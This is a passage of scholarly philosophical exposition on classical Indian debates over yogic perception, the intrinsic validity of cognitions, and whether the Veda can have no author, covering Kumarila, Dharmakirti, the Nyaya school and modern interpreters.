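Taber, in *Yoga and our Epistemic Predicament*, considers which side has the better philosophical argument. He examines the Buddhist case as made by Ratnakirti, who wrote a proof of omniscience in the first half of the eleventh century. Ratnakirti argues that any mental state can become vivid if a person cultivates it attentively, without interruption and for a long time. His example is again the lovesick man, who talks to the woman as though she were in the room. In his account, the Buddha cultivated the four noble truths in this way, so they could become vivid to him. Since these truths apply to everything past, present and future, he could have a vivid awareness of everything.

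The example is awkward because the woman is not there. Vachaspati Mishra, who wrote a commentary on Mandana's *Vidhiviveka* as well as the Samkhya work on sacrifice, had already made this point. Suppose a man sees smoke on a ridge, infers a fire and meditates on it until he can picture it vividly. When he climbs the ridge, the real fire will usually look quite different, because his picture came from meditation and not from the fire.

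Ratnakirti replied that nobody meditates on a fire, since a man who is cold walks towards it. More seriously, he said that only the right kind of meditation frees the mind from its usual limits, because it destroys ignorance and craving, while a lover's brooding strengthens both. Taber thinks that this answer ruins the proof. An inference needs a familiar example that both sides accept, and Ratnakirti has given up the lover, the only one he had. He needs another in which the right kind of meditation led to a true vision of something hidden, but he cannot cite yogis, because their visions are what he is trying to prove.

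Taber adds that many people meditate for years and see nothing. Ratnakirti could say that they should have meditated longer, but then no amount of failure would count against his claim. Mimamsakas could also answer every proof with a counterproof. For example, they could argue that the Buddha was not omniscient because he was a living being with senses who spoke and could be known by others, as are ordinary people, who are not omniscient. This argument is hardly conclusive, and Mandana conceded that an omniscient person might speak. But it appeals to ordinary experience, as any inference must, and ordinary experience does not include yogic perception.

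Taber thinks nobody can prove yogic perception either possible or impossible. He compares Kumarila's principle with Hume's argument that reports of miracles are never credible enough to outweigh our experience of the laws of nature. He says that this attitude, applied too strictly, would have made people dismiss reports of the New World, X-rays and black holes. Scientists revise their theories when new experiences force them to. But he adds that yogic perception is still extremely unlikely because it conflicts with current science, and that other people usually cannot repeat or check what a yogi reports.

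His one reason to keep an open mind is that healthy and rational societies would be unlikely to value hallucinations so highly. This seems weak, because the Buddhists, the Jains or both placed enormous value on a mistake. Buddhists reported that their founder had seen that there is no self, while Jains reported that theirs had seen countless eternal souls.

### Telling insight from delusion

Dharmakirti knew that a vivid vision may be false, as the visions of lovers and grieving fathers are. Some Buddhist meditators even train themselves to see a decaying corpse where there is none. He therefore counted a yogi's vision as perception only if other means of knowledge, chiefly reasoning, supported its object. This test is sensible, but it leaves a meditator little chance of discovering dharma. His vision that an act leads to a good rebirth would pass only if people could establish the same thing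 by reasoning, in which case they wouldn't need the vision to know it.

Jayanta's standard is easier to meet. He says that the visions of lovers and mourners are false because something overrides them, as when the lover reaches out and finds nobody there, but that nothing overrides a sage's perception of dharma. A Mimamsaka cannot dismiss this without argument, since he says much the same about the Veda. But a lover finds out that he is wrong because other people can look at the same spot, whereas nobody else can check what a sage perceives. Kumarila also thought that sages override one another. In a verse that Shantarakshita quotes, he asks why Kapila, the founder of Samkhya, was not omniscient if the Buddha was, and why they disagreed if both were.

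Ratnakirti answered that the Buddha taught that all things are momentary and have no self, which Buddhists could prove and rival sages denied. That might show that the Buddha was the better philosopher, but not that he could see the results of acts, just as a good grammarian may know nothing about eclipses.

In the third stage of his attack, Kumarila raises a further difficulty for people who hear a sage's teaching. He argues that a Buddha without desires would have no motive to do anything, including teach. Dharmakirti had a good reply to this kind of argument, that people can also speak out of compassion. But some Buddhists said that the Buddha sat in meditation without speaking, while teachings came out of the walls around him, as wishes come true near a magic jewel. Kumarila responds, in Kataoka's translation in *Is the Buddha just like a demon?*, that only a devotee could find this attractive.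 Anyone else would want to know whether the voice in the wall belonged to the Buddha, a prankster or a goblin. A Buddhist could ask him something similar about the Veda, whose sentences also reach their hearers without a speaker who could vouch for them.

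## Whether a cognition needs outside confirmation

If a Buddhist asked who could vouch for the Veda, a Mimamsaka would deny that anybody had to. Under the Mimamsa doctrine of intrinsic validity (*svatah pramanya*), any definite cognition, whether from scripture or elsewhere, counts as valid from the moment it occurs until something overrides it. A cognition, in this sense, is a single event of awareness, such as seeing a pot or understanding a sentence. On the opposite view, extrinsic validity, a cognition counts as valid only when something else confirms it.

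### Shabara's argument

Shabara defended belief in the agnihotra injunction by arguing that people understand it and nobody can show it is false. As Dan Arnold explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kumarila, a hearer can reasonably ignore a sentence that leaves him in doubt, but he may act on a definite thought until he learns it is false.

This is unlikely to move a sceptic, who will say that anyone who makes promises about the afterlife owes him some evidence. Arnold expects most readers to agree with the sceptic. He thinks Kumarila did better by raising a question about all the means of knowledge, including perception. When a man sees a jar, is he entitled to believe it is there, or must he first find out that his eyesight is reliable?

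### The regress

Kumarila considers three other positions before he defends his own. The first is that cognitions are both valid and invalid by nature, which he thinks is a contradiction. The second is that they are neither until something else settles the matter. Kumarila calls this impossible, but Dixit, in *Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony*, sees nothing wrong with it, because its defenders need only say that when a cognition arises nobody yet knows whether it is valid. The third is that cognitions are invalid by nature and become valid through something else. Kumarila holds the reverse, that validity is intrinsic and invalidity comes from outside. Łucyszyna, writing on the Samkhya position, argues that this is the only account of invalidity compatible with intrinsic validity.

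His main argument is in verse 47 of his chapter on aphorism 1.1.2. With the steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that no cognition is valid until another cognition certifies it.
2. The certifying cognition is also a cognition.
3. It therefore needs a certifier of its own, which needs another, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody would ever have a valid cognition.
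5. But people do know a great many things. Otherwise, as Kumarila's commentators liked to put it, the whole world would be blind.

Therefore, at least some cognitions are valid without a certifier.

Kumarila concludes that all cognitions, not just some, are credible without outside confirmation. He reasons that nothing else can give a cognition a capacity it lacks. If his opponent ends the regress at a cognition that needs no confirmation, Kumarila asks why the original cognition needed any. This is a good question, but the regress does not rule out an opponent who has a reason to trust one kind of cognition immediately and require confirmation for the others.

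### Successful action as a test

Buddhists claimed to have such a reason. Parthasarathi Mishra, an eleventh-century follower of Kumarila, describes their view. People sometimes seem to see a jar when there is none, so they cannot tell from its appearance whether it is really there. They find out by using it, for instance to carry water.

Kumarila agreed that a man could discover he had been wrong about the jar by trying to carry water in it. But he denied that success supports the man's first cognition in a different way than sight does. The man's awareness that he is carrying water is another cognition, and if he may trust that one immediately, he could have trusted his eyes just as immediately.

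Shantarakshita did not accept that Buddhists were committed to certifying everything. In a verse translated in *Early Tibetan Ideas on the Ascertainment of Validity*, he contrasts the strict rule of his opponents with his own side's lack of one: some cognitions are valid by themselves and others because of further cognitions. The regress does not touch this position. He still has to explain the difference, but there is a plausible explanation. A thirsty man who sees water in the distance may be looking at a mirage. Once he has drunk and is no longer thirsty, he has what he wanted, and there is much less left for him to be wrong about. (He could still be dreaming.)

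Nyaya philosophers also thought that people establish a cognition's validity from outside it, typically by successful action. They answered the regress by saying that a person can act on a cognition before confirming it. He looks for confirmation when he has some reason to doubt, and he stops when the doubt is gone, usually after a step or two. The thirsty man walks over, drinks and infers that he was right about the water, without checking whether he really drank.

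Jayanta argued that people can reasonably act on an unchecked belief about visible things, because they will soon find out if it is false. A sacrifice, however, takes a great deal of money and trouble, and the sacrificer will not see heaven in this life. Jayanta concluded that a sensible man wants to know that the Veda is reliable before he pays for the rite.

Das (2022), in *Knowledge and Independent Checks in Mīmāṃsā*, reconstructs the case Kumarila's followers made against the demand for an independent check, and finds a tension between that demand and a plausible principle connecting knowledge with action. Bandurin (2025), in *Pārthasārathi Contra Sucarita*, summarises the principle as saying that a person can rationally act on an appearance only if he already takes it for knowledge. If so, testing by action comes too late, because a man who takes a jar to the well to find out whether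 it is a jar, for example, has already treated it as one.

But people often act on a guess. A man who cannot tell whether he is looking at a post or a person can walk closer to find out without first deciding which it is. He does have to assume other things, such as that the ground is firm, so the Mimamsakas are right that every test relies on some untested cognitions. It does not follow that he must already trust the cognition he is testing.

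A mistaken belief can also lead to a useful result. Bandurin imagines people who dig up a whole vegetable garden looking for fishing worms and find none. They now have well-dug beds, but they were wrong about the worms. A Nyaya philosopher would have to say that an action confirms a belief only when it turns out as the belief led the person to expect.

### Two ways to lose validity

In verse 53 Kumarila says that a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition, and that it can lose its validity in two ways. Another cognition can contradict it, as when a man sees what he takes to be silver on the beach, picks it up and sees that it is mother-of-pearl. Or someone can discover a fault in whatever caused the cognition.

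Keating's *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing* explains Parthasarathi's example of a fault, in which a man sees a shell as yellow and then realises that he has an eye disease. He takes longer to work out his mistake than in the case of the silver, because "I have an eye disease" is not about the shell and he has to reason that the yellow came from his eyes. With speech, the corresponding fault is a speaker who does not know what he is talking about or does not mean to tell the truth.

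In verse 60, Kumarila says that where no one has discovered a fault, no one should suspect one without evidence. Someone who cannot tell whether they are seeing a post or a person has no valid cognition, because doubt is not a definite cognition. But according to the early commentator Umveka, whom McCrea (2018) translates in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, a reasonable person who definitely sees something should not doubt it merely because people have been wrong on other occasions.

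An overriding cognition can be wrong too. If the man who sees the shell as yellow learns that his doctor confused him with another patient, he is entitled to believe again that it is yellow. Kumarila says that after three or four cognitions people look no further. McCrea takes this as a rule of thumb, because Kumarila elsewhere denies that later confirmation gives a cognition any extra validity, and because a fifth cognition could still override the fourth.

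On Arnold's reading, a later cognition overrides an earlier one only if it strikes the person as a correction. Someone who sees a straight stick look bent in water, for example, does not usually conclude that he was wrong to think it straight.

Dixit makes a more basic objection in *Verbal Testimony*, his discussion of Kumarila on language. A cognition that nobody has proved invalid may still be invalid. This is especially clear with words, since Kumarila himself says, in a verse translated in *Slokavārtika*, that a word can make someone think of a thing that is altogether absent. Kumarila adds that such a cognition is confirmed as valid when it has no defects, and Dixit asks why it needs confirming if it was already valid.

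### What the commentators meant by validity

Dixit's objections are decisive if "valid" means "true". Kumarila's commentators disagreed about whether it does, and McCrea compares the three whose comments on the passage survive: Umveka, who wrote around 700, Sucaritamishra and Parthasarathi. (Scholars are unsure of the order of the last two. Arnold puts Sucaritamishra about fifty years after Parthasarathi, although Parthasarathi criticises his views.)

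Umveka took validity to be truth, meaning a cognition's agreement with its object. Someone who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver also has a cognition, so being a cognition is not enough to be valid. Umveka therefore confined the doctrine to true cognitions. He read "intrinsically" as "from its own causes": whatever produces a true cognition also makes it true, and no additional good quality is needed. A false cognition does need something extra, a fault in the causes.

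Parthasarathi thought that reading validity as truth made Kumarila's text absurd. Kumarila says that a later cognition can take away an earlier one's validity. If validity were truth, the silver the man thought he saw would have been real until he picked it up. The regress would also disappear, because good eyesight can help produce a true cognition without anyone knowing that the eyesight is good. The regress begins only if people have to know their eyesight is good before they may trust what they see.

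Parthasarathi also objected that a doctrine limited to cognitions already known to be true could not help to persuade opponents of Mimamsa, who do not grant that the Veda gives true cognitions. He therefore extended the doctrine to every definite cognition, including those that later turn out to be false. On Arnold's interpretation, all of these cognitions have justification that further evidence can defeat. The man on the beach was justified in believing that he saw silver, although there was none there.

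McCrea reads Parthasarathi a little differently. He thinks that for Parthasarathi, too, "validity" means truth, and that every definite cognition initially *appears* to have it. Keating points out that on both interpretations a person may believe what he sees until something defeats it, though he could be wrong.

Modern critics have sometimes judged Umveka too harshly. Taber and Arnold both argued that on his account a person would have to investigate the causes of a cognition before knowing that it was valid, which would make validity extrinsic after all. McCrea replies that Umveka explicitly denies this, as his remark about unreasonable doubt shows. In practice, Umveka lets people trust their cognitions just as Parthasarathi does.

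Sucaritamishra took a more radical view, asking what validity could be apart from a definite conviction that something is so. A man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver goes after it exactly as he would real silver, so he evidently has no doubt. For Sucaritamishra, the man's cognition is really valid at that moment and stops being valid when he sees the mother-of-pearl. Sucaritamishra openly accepted that a cognition could be valid first and invalid later, which Parthasarathi thought absurd.

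McCrea prefers this reading because it lets Kumarila mean one thing by "validity" throughout. He compares it with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists can replace one theory with another without getting closer to a final truth. Bandurin objects with the case of a mental patient who is convinced that he is Napoleon. The patient's conviction is definite and nothing has overridden it for him, but everyone else is just as convinced that he is not Napoleon. If neither conviction can correspond to a fact, Sucaritamishra cannot explain why the patient is the one who is wrong.

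The objection matters for the Veda because a Mimamsaka wants to say that a Buddhist who rejects the agnihotra is mistaken. On Sucaritamishra's reading, the Mimamsaka's cognition is certainly valid, but only in the sense in which the cognition of silver was. A Mimamsaka would want Umveka's sense of "valid", but a Buddhist will not grant that the Vedic cognition is valid in that sense. Parthasarathi's position is the most useful in a debate because it gives the Mimamsaka a right to his belief while leaving open whether the belief is true.

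### Rival scriptures

A Buddhist can make the same argument. Suppose a monk teaches that anyone who desires heaven should worship at a shrine of the Buddha. If the agnihotra injunction deserves belief because people understand it and cannot refute it, so does the monk's injunction, and so does any invented promise of a reward after death.

The usual Mimamsa answer, that the monk is a person and may be ignorant or dishonest, is not enough by Kumarila's own standard. He told people not to suspect faults without evidence, and Umveka told them not to doubt one cognition because others had been false. Listeners who followed this advice would believe the monk until they caught him lying.

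Kumarila's argument against perceiving dharma gives him a better answer. If no human being can perceive or infer where worship leads, neither the monk nor the Buddha had any way of finding out. The listener's cognition then has a specific fault in its cause, and he has a reason to doubt it, as he would if he learned that a man who described the colour of a shell had been blind from birth. This seems to be the right reply for a Mimamsaka, but it works only against people who accept that nobody can perceive dharma, and Buddhists think that the Buddha did.

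Rival teachings also contradict one another, so each gives the other's followers a contrary cognition. A man may hear from the Veda that animal sacrifice leads to heaven and from a Jain that it leads to suffering. These two definite cognitions cannot both be true, and the doctrine of intrinsic validity gives him no way to choose between them.

Keating considers a Buddhist who argues that the Mimamsaka does not really know what the agnihotra does. This gives the Mimamsaka a reason to doubt, and Kumarila says that doubtful testimony cannot be a means of knowledge. The Mimamsaka therefore has to defend his belief with facts about testimony and the Veda that the injunction itself did not give him. Keating concludes that for Kumarila a person can know something without being in a position to know that he knows it. Knowing that he knows it takes further reasoning. So a Mimamsaka may simply believe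 the Veda until a Buddhist challenges him, but he cannot win the debate by repeating that nobody has refuted it.

Arnold treats intrinsic validity and the eternity of the Veda as logically independent. If intrinsic validity is correct, a person who understands the Veda's injunctions is justified in believing them until he finds a reason not to, even if the Veda is an ordinary human book, and the same is true of followers of other scriptures. Arnold notes that the American philosopher William Alston developed a very similar theory in 1991 to defend theistic religious practices, whereas Kumarila argued against theism.

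The Veda's lack of an author helps only if sentences deserve belief by default. If cognitions needed outside confirmation, an eternal, authorless Veda would be free from any author's ignorance or dishonesty, but it would also lack the support of an author's knowledge and honesty, so a reader would have no more reason to believe it than to disbelieve it. A Mimamsaka who holds both that the Veda is eternal and authorless and that cognitions need no outside confirmation can say that the Veda is unique, because neither a contrary observation nor a faulty speaker could ever override it.

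Arnold thinks that many critics have rejected Kumarila's theory of knowledge because it was used to defend the Veda. Jayanta, for example, attacked it mainly by arguing that a text must have an author. Even if he was right, this does not show that a person who sees a jar must check his eyesight before believing the jar is there. According to *Philosophy And Vedic Exegesis In Mimamsa*, Halbfass had no doubt that Mimamsakas developed the doctrine to defend the Veda, but he still considered it an important contribution to philosophy.

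The two doctrines together have a weakness that neither has alone. A man who has carried water in the same jar for a month has repeatedly tested his belief in the jar, while the belief that the agnihotra leads to heaven has never been tested. Most people would think the first belief better supported. Kumarila cannot easily agree, because he holds that later confirmation adds nothing to a cognition's validity, and so he has to give both beliefs the same standing.

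## Whether a text can have no author and still be true

Someone who doubts a statement will look for a fault in the speaker. Mimamsakas thought the Veda had no speaker to find fault with. They called this *apaurusheyatva*, or authorlessness, and meant that no person, human or divine, composed the Veda.

### What goes wrong when people speak

Kumarila held that a statement is false only because its speaker is ignorant or dishonest. Eltschinger (2007) sets out this reasoning at length in *Penser l'autorité des Écritures* before turning to Dharmakirti's attack on it. The book's chapter *Sur l'incréation et les versions réalistes de la relation entre parole* collects Kumarila's lists of what distorts people's judgement, including desire, hostility, drunkenness, greed, pride, shame, hunger and thirst.

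The Mimamsaka Shabara accepted a trustworthy man's word about things the man could have observed. But he compared people who talk about invisible matters to people born blind talking about colours. On this view, the Veda would lack authority even if it had an honest author, because he could not have known what result the agnihotra brings.

If false statements come only from speakers, a text that never had a speaker contains no false statements. Kumarila still had to show that the Veda is such a text, and nearly all his evidence concerns how brahmins passed it on or the nature of language.

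### An author nobody remembers

Brahmins had taught the Veda from teacher to pupil for as long as anyone knew, and Mimamsakas said that nobody in the line remembered who composed it. Buddhist commentators credited Jaimini with this argument. *Sur l'éternité du Veda*, another chapter of Eltschinger's book, finds no sign of it in his aphorisms and traces it to a passing remark by Shabara.

The obvious objection is that the Veda had an author who lived long ago and was forgotten. The Vrittikara answered this objection in the case of a supposed inventor of word meanings, arguing that people cannot use an invented term unless they accept its inventor's authority. The grammarian Panini, for example, made *vriddhi*, an ordinary word for growth, the technical name of a group of vowels. A student who has never heard of Panini's grammar will not understand the word in that sense.

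Kumarila saw that this argument is weak for everyday words, since people can learn what "cow" means by watching how others use the word. He thought it much stronger for the Veda. Sacrificers cannot check claims about heaven, so if the rites had rested on somebody's word, they would have needed to know whose. People who pay for a promise usually do ask who made it, but in many societies people also perform expensive rites simply because their parents did, without knowing who began them.

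Opponents pointed out that parts of the Veda seem to name its authors. Some passages attribute it to the creator god Prajapati. Kumarila classed these as *arthavada*, passages that praise a rite to encourage people to perform it, and said that nobody need take them as reports of fact. Some versions of the Veda also bear men's names, such as the Kathaka, named after Katha. Shabara answered that Katha had only taught that version, though exceptionally well. According to tradition, the teacher Vaishampayana studied all the versions, whereas Katha specialised in this one.

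Shabara had similar trouble with names inside the text. "Pravahani" would normally mean "son of Pravahana", and a text that mentions a man's son can hardly have existed before the man, so Shabara gave the word another meaning. He insisted elsewhere that the most direct interpretation of a sentence is best, but he departed from that rule here to protect the doctrine.

Kumarila added an inference from the way people learn the Veda. Every recitation today follows a teacher's recitation, so he argued that every earlier one must have too, and that there was never a first. But people also learn the epic *Mahabharata* from their teachers, and it has an author. Kumarila replied that everyone remembers its author, the sage Vyasa. This reply saves the conclusion about the Veda, but the inference then works only for texts whose authors nobody remembers, so it adds very little to the argument from memory.

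In the *Tantravarttika*, Kumarila imagines a critic who applies this argument to the Buddha's teaching. The critic says that the Buddha merely expounded an eternal teaching, as Katha did, and that people call it "the word of the Buddha" for that reason. Kumarila replies partly with abuse, saying that Buddhists are copying Mimamsa out of envy, have forgotten their own doctrine that everything lasts only a moment, and have scriptures full of bad Sanskrit. His serious answer is that people firmly remember the Buddha as an author. Some Buddhists, however, held a view close to the critic's. Eltschinger reports that a work of the Vaibhashika school describes certain names as having an uncreated relation to their meanings, which each Buddha is the first to discover and teach.

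Dharmakirti scorned the appeal to memory. People often forget who made something, such as a village well, without concluding that nobody made it. Not everyone had forgotten the Veda's authors either, since Buddhist scriptures name ancient sages who composed the mantras. Mimamsakas would dismiss those reports as hostile, but then their claim that nobody remembers an author holds only within their own tradition. Eltschinger borrows the historian Sheldon Pollock's word "anonymity" for the argument's starting point, and many anonymous works had authors.

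### Whether anyone could have invented language

In aphorism 1.1.5, Jaimini calls the relation between a word and its meaning *autpattika*, "original" or "inborn". *Śabda-vyāpāra-vicāra* explains that he and Shabara were denying that anyone created the relation after the word and its meaning existed. They did not think the two were physically joined, since then saying "razor" would cut the speaker's mouth. For Kumarila, the relation is a pair of matching capacities. The word "cow" can express cows, and cows can be expressed by it.

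The Vrittikara gave several reasons why nobody could have set up the relations between words and their meanings. Several inventors could not have met and agreed on the meanings, and a single inventor could not have made everyone else adopt his. He would also have had to name things that did not exist yet. The Vrittikara's best argument is that the inventor would already have needed a language. To tell people "call this animal a cow", he would have had to use words they understood, and anyone who had supplied those words earlier would have faced the same difficulty.

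Pointing does not obviously help. Someone who sees a man point at a cow and make a noise has to realise that he is naming something, and that he is naming the animal and not its colour. Arnold, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this argument with Ludwig Wittgenstein's criticism of Augustine's account of learning to speak. Wittgenstein thought Augustine had described a child as if he were a foreigner who already has one language and only has to learn another.

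Critics asked why, if the relation is inborn, nobody understands a word on first hearing it. Mimamsakas answered that people have to learn the relation but do not create it by learning it. A child hears one adult tell another to bring the cow and sees the second adult bring it. The child infers that the second adult understood, and concludes that the word must be able to express that animal. The adults learned in the same way from their own elders, and this chain of learning has no beginning. Bhartrihari compares this to kinship in the *Vakyapadiya*. Someone has to tell us that a certain woman is a certain man's mother, but telling us does not make her his mother.

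The puzzle about the first naming rules out only a language that someone created by declaring what its words meant. Words could have developed gradually from cries and gestures, as people came to expect certain responses to certain sounds. Nobody would then have needed to explain the first word, and there might not have been a definite first word. The story of the child fits this account equally well, because it explains how each generation learns its language from the last, and this would happen whether or not language had a beginning.

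Kumarila also admitted that parents name their children. He said that "Devadatta" has a permanent capacity to denote, and that parents merely apply it to one boy for a time. The permanent capacity seems unnecessary here, because everyone can use the name once the parents have chosen it and the neighbours have learned it.

He went further and held that the individual sounds of Sanskrit are eternal, and that speakers only make them audible. Buddhists objected that people produce sounds, just as potters produce jars. Another objection was that a word cannot be a single eternal thing if many people can say it at the same moment. Mimamsakas replied that people in different places see the sun rise at different points, although there is only one sun. According to *Indian Logic*, Jayanta saw that they defended the eternity of letters as a step towards proving the eternity of the Veda, so he set out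 to refute the claim about letters first.

An opponent could accept everything Kumarila says about language and still hold that the Veda has an author. Poets compose new verses by arranging existing letters and words, and someone may have arranged those of the Veda. Commenting on Kumarila, Parthasarathi raises the objection that the Vedas could have had a maker even if nobody remembers a maker of word meanings. Kumarila answers that the same method will establish that neither had a maker. But the puzzle about the first naming has no counterpart for the text, because a person who already speaks Sanskrit can compose a sentence. The case for an authorless Veda therefore falls back on memory and the line of teachers.

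### Dharmakirti on faults and virtues

Dharmakirti also asks what would follow if the Veda really had no author, in the first chapter of his main work, the *Pramanavarttika*. Eltschinger translates part of this chapter in *Traduction française annotée de PVSV 107,14–141,17*. In verse 224 Dharmakirti states the Mimamsa view that an authorless statement must be true because the faults that make statements false belong to people. In the next verse he replies that the virtues that make statements true also belong to people, and asks why an authorless statement should not then be false.

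In his own commentary he explains that a man driven by desire tells lies, while a compassionate man tells the truth. If a text has no author, there is therefore no reason to expect it to be true, just as there is no reason to fear that it lies.

Kumarila had already denied that truth depends on virtue. He thought that a speaker's good qualities only prevent faults, and that a statement is true on its own if no faults affect it. A text without an author has no speaker whose faults could affect it. This argument depends on the doctrine of intrinsic validity.

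Suppose the tide leaves marks on a beach that happen to read "there is gold under the tree". Nobody is lying, but few people would start digging, because the marks could have looked the same if there were no gold. An honest neighbour, though, would probably not have said this unless he had seen the gold. His honesty connects what he says with what is there, and Dharmakirti seems right that this is more than an absence of faults. A Mimamsaka would say that the Veda is not an accident, because it has always existed. He would still have to explain why a sentence that has always existed should correctly describe what happens to people who offer milk into a fire.

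Dharmakirti then argues that an authorless text would have no meaning. He compares words to winks and gestures, which mean whatever people agree they mean. In his view, a statement is human if people gave it its meaning, even if nobody produced its sounds. If people settled the meaning of the Vedic sounds, they could have made mistakes. If nobody did, as one of his commentators puts it, the sounds have no more meaning than the cawing of crows.

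Mimamsakas deny that people made the meanings of words by agreement. But they admit that each person has to learn what words mean, and a learner can make mistakes. Even an eternal relation between words and meanings would not guarantee that today's brahmins have understood the Veda correctly.

### Eating dog meat

Dharmakirti pressed this point in what Eltschinger, Krasser and Taber (2012), in *Can the Veda speak?*, call his final assault on the doctrine. If a man says something puzzling, his listeners can ask him what he meant. The Veda has no speaker to ask, and its sentences do not come with an explanation of their own meaning. Nor can anyone check an interpretation against the facts, because Mimamsakas themselves insist that no human being can see what leads to heaven. Dharmakirti therefore asks how they know that "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" does not mean that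 he should eat dog meat. (He chose the example to offend, since dog meat was about the most polluting food a brahmin could imagine.)

Mimamsakas reply that Vedic words are the words of ordinary speech. Anyone who knows Sanskrit knows what "fire" and "offer" mean, and that neither has to do with eating dogs. Shabara did not think people needed a special revelation to understand the injunctions.

This answers the dog meat objection if the Veda uses words in their ordinary senses. Dharmakirti also needs a similar reply for his own works. Readers today cannot ask him what he meant, and they understand his verses because they know how people used Sanskrit. Buddhists who appeal to the Buddha's intention are in the same position, since they have to infer it from his words.

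However, readers have a reason to take Dharmakirti's words in their usual senses, because he wanted people to understand him and be convinced. An authorless text has always contained the word "fire", so nobody chose the word in order to be understood. A Mimamsaka can reply that words have the same capacities wherever they occur. That is consistent with his theory of language, but an opponent who thinks that meaning depends on what speakers intend has no reason to accept it.

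Mimamsakas also departed from ordinary speech when it suited them. Most people thought of heaven as a place where gods live among beautiful nymphs, but Shabara defined it as happiness. Dharmakirti criticized this, because people who set aside common usage for the most important word in the sentence have little basis for relying on it for the others. Mimamsakas can answer that common usage is only where interpretation starts and that they have reasons for leaving it, but those reasons then come from human interpreters.

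Dharmakirti illustrates this with two men who tell a traveller the way. One says, "This post says that this is the road." The other says, "I say so." In both cases the traveller relies on a man's word. In Dharmakirti's view, a sacrificer who follows a Mimamsaka's reading of the Veda likewise relies on the Mimamsaka.

The dog-meat argument shows that people still rely on human judgement when they learn from a text with no author, though it does not show that the usual reading is wrong or even unlikely. Kumarila could accept this reliance in ordinary matters, where he thought people should trust a judgement until they find something wrong with it. It is more awkward for the Veda, which was supposed to be better than a Buddhist sermon because it had nothing human in it that could go wrong.

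### Jayanta and the Charvakas

Jayanta did not want to discredit the sacrifices, but he thought that the Veda must have had a composer, and that this was God. He argued that the Veda is an arrangement of words, and that such arrangements have an author, as every text of known origin does. Kumarila knew this argument and had put forward his inference about recitations to counter it, based on the observation that every recitation people have witnessed follows an earlier one.

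Jayanta has the stronger argument here. He can accept what Kumarila observes, because people can keep repeating a text long after someone composed it, as they do with the *Mahabharata*. Kumarila has to treat the Veda as an exception to what Jayanta observes. Kumarila's own principle that people in the past were like people today makes this exception harder to defend, since people today compose hymns and ritual manuals, and there seems to be no reason people in the past could not have.

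A Charvaka would agree that the Veda had authors but deny that God was one of them. In verses that the fourteenth-century writer Madhava quotes, the Charvakas call its authors buffoons, knaves and demons, and describe the agnihotra as a livelihood for people without sense or energy. These insults prove nothing, and the Charvakas knew no more than anyone else about who composed the Veda. But the verses do suggest a possible motive for composing it. Priests received fees for performing sacrifices, and because no one could check whether the dead had reached heaven, false promises could last for centuries undetected.

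### Mohanty and Bilimoria

The modern philosopher J. N. Mohanty denies that words alone can produce knowledge, as the Mimamsakas need them to. A sentence can make a listener understand what would be the case if it were true. Someone who hears that the agnihotra leads to heaven can understand that claim in this way. But Mohanty thinks the listener also needs some warrant to know that the claim is true, and understanding the sentence does not supply one. At best, an injunction gives the listener beliefs about what he ought to do.

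Prabhakara holds that an injunction conveys a duty, so he could accept part of this, but he would still call the hearer's grasp of the duty knowledge. Mohanty's view is a bigger problem for Kumarila and Mandana, because it allows a listener to understand what the Veda says about the results of acts but not to know that it is true.

Purushottama Bilimoria, who has defended the idea of authorless testimony for decades, calls this problem the Mohanty-Gettier paradox. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. Bilimoria's answer draws on phenomenology and on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who stressed that people always understand things from within a language and a tradition they did not create. Gadamer also held that the meaning of a written text does not depend on what its writer had in mind.

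If Gadamer is right, Dharmakirti was wrong to conclude that a text without an intention behind it has no meaning. A community that has recited and interpreted the Veda for centuries can give its words a settled meaning without consulting an author. But this does not meet Mohanty's demand, because a reader who belongs to a tradition can understand its myths and still wonder whether they are true.

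Bilimoria is more convincing when he insists that words can pass on knowledge. People know their own date of birth only because others told them, and it would be odd to say that they merely believe it. But somebody was present at the birth. Mimamsakas deny that anyone ever had comparable access to dharma, so they cannot use this kind of testimony as a model for the Veda.

### Pollock on what the doctrine concealed

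Pollock's criticism that Mimamsa made one social order look natural applies especially to the claim that the Veda has no author. A text without an author has no date or place of origin, and no one can ask whose interests it was written to serve. When Shabara denied that "Pravahani" referred to a man's son, he removed one of the few clues that the text came from a particular society. Pollock thinks this reading of the Veda also helped discourage the writing of history in Sanskrit, because other branches of learning modelled themselves on a text that seemed to have no history.

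Brahmins benefited from the doctrine that the Veda has no author. They taught the Veda and officiated at the sacrifices, and the *Mimamsa Sutra* excludes shudras from performing them. If a king or a priest had drawn up these arrangements, a later king could have changed them, but nobody could repeal an injunction that had always existed.

This is a reason to be suspicious of the doctrine, but it does not refute it. *Philosophy And Vedic Exegesis In Mimamsa* reports Halbfass's observation that Shabara, Kumarila and Prabhakara did not try to derive their theories of knowledge and language from the Veda, but argued for them on grounds that an outsider could examine. The strength of the puzzle about the first naming does not depend on who gains from it. The argument from memory is more vulnerable to suspicion, because it relies on brahmins' word that their teachers never mentioned an author,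 and brahmins had a good deal to lose if one were found.

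## How Nyaya and the Buddhists test scripture

Nyaya philosophers and Buddhists rejected the idea of a text without a speaker. They thought words can inform people about unseen things only if the speaker knew about those things, so they had to explain how a listener could find out whether the speaker knew. The listener cannot check claims about heaven against the facts. Vatsyayana uses "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" as an example of something people learn from words alone, because an ordinary person can see neither heaven nor a sign of it. He agrees with Kumarila up to this point.

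### The reliable speaker

Aphorism 1.1.7 of the *Nyaya Sutra* defines testimony as the statement of a reliable person. Vatsyayana required such a person to be honest, to know the matter directly, and to be able to put it into words. Picascia (2023) points out in *Our epistemic dependence on others* that Jayanta thought the demand for direct knowledge too strict. Someone who has inferred a fire from smoke, for example, can also inform others about it.

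A speaker need not be holy to meet the definition. Vachaspati Mishra remarks that a robber who has taken everything a traveller owns will still show him the right road if he asks, since the robber no longer has any motive to mislead him. *There is only “Philosophy”* (Freschi 2017) discusses a harder case, that of a liar who is himself mistaken. A robber who wants to send the traveller the wrong way might confuse left and right and point out the correct road. The traveller would then have a true belief, but Nyaya philosophers would have to deny that he had learned the way by testimony, because the speaker was not honest.

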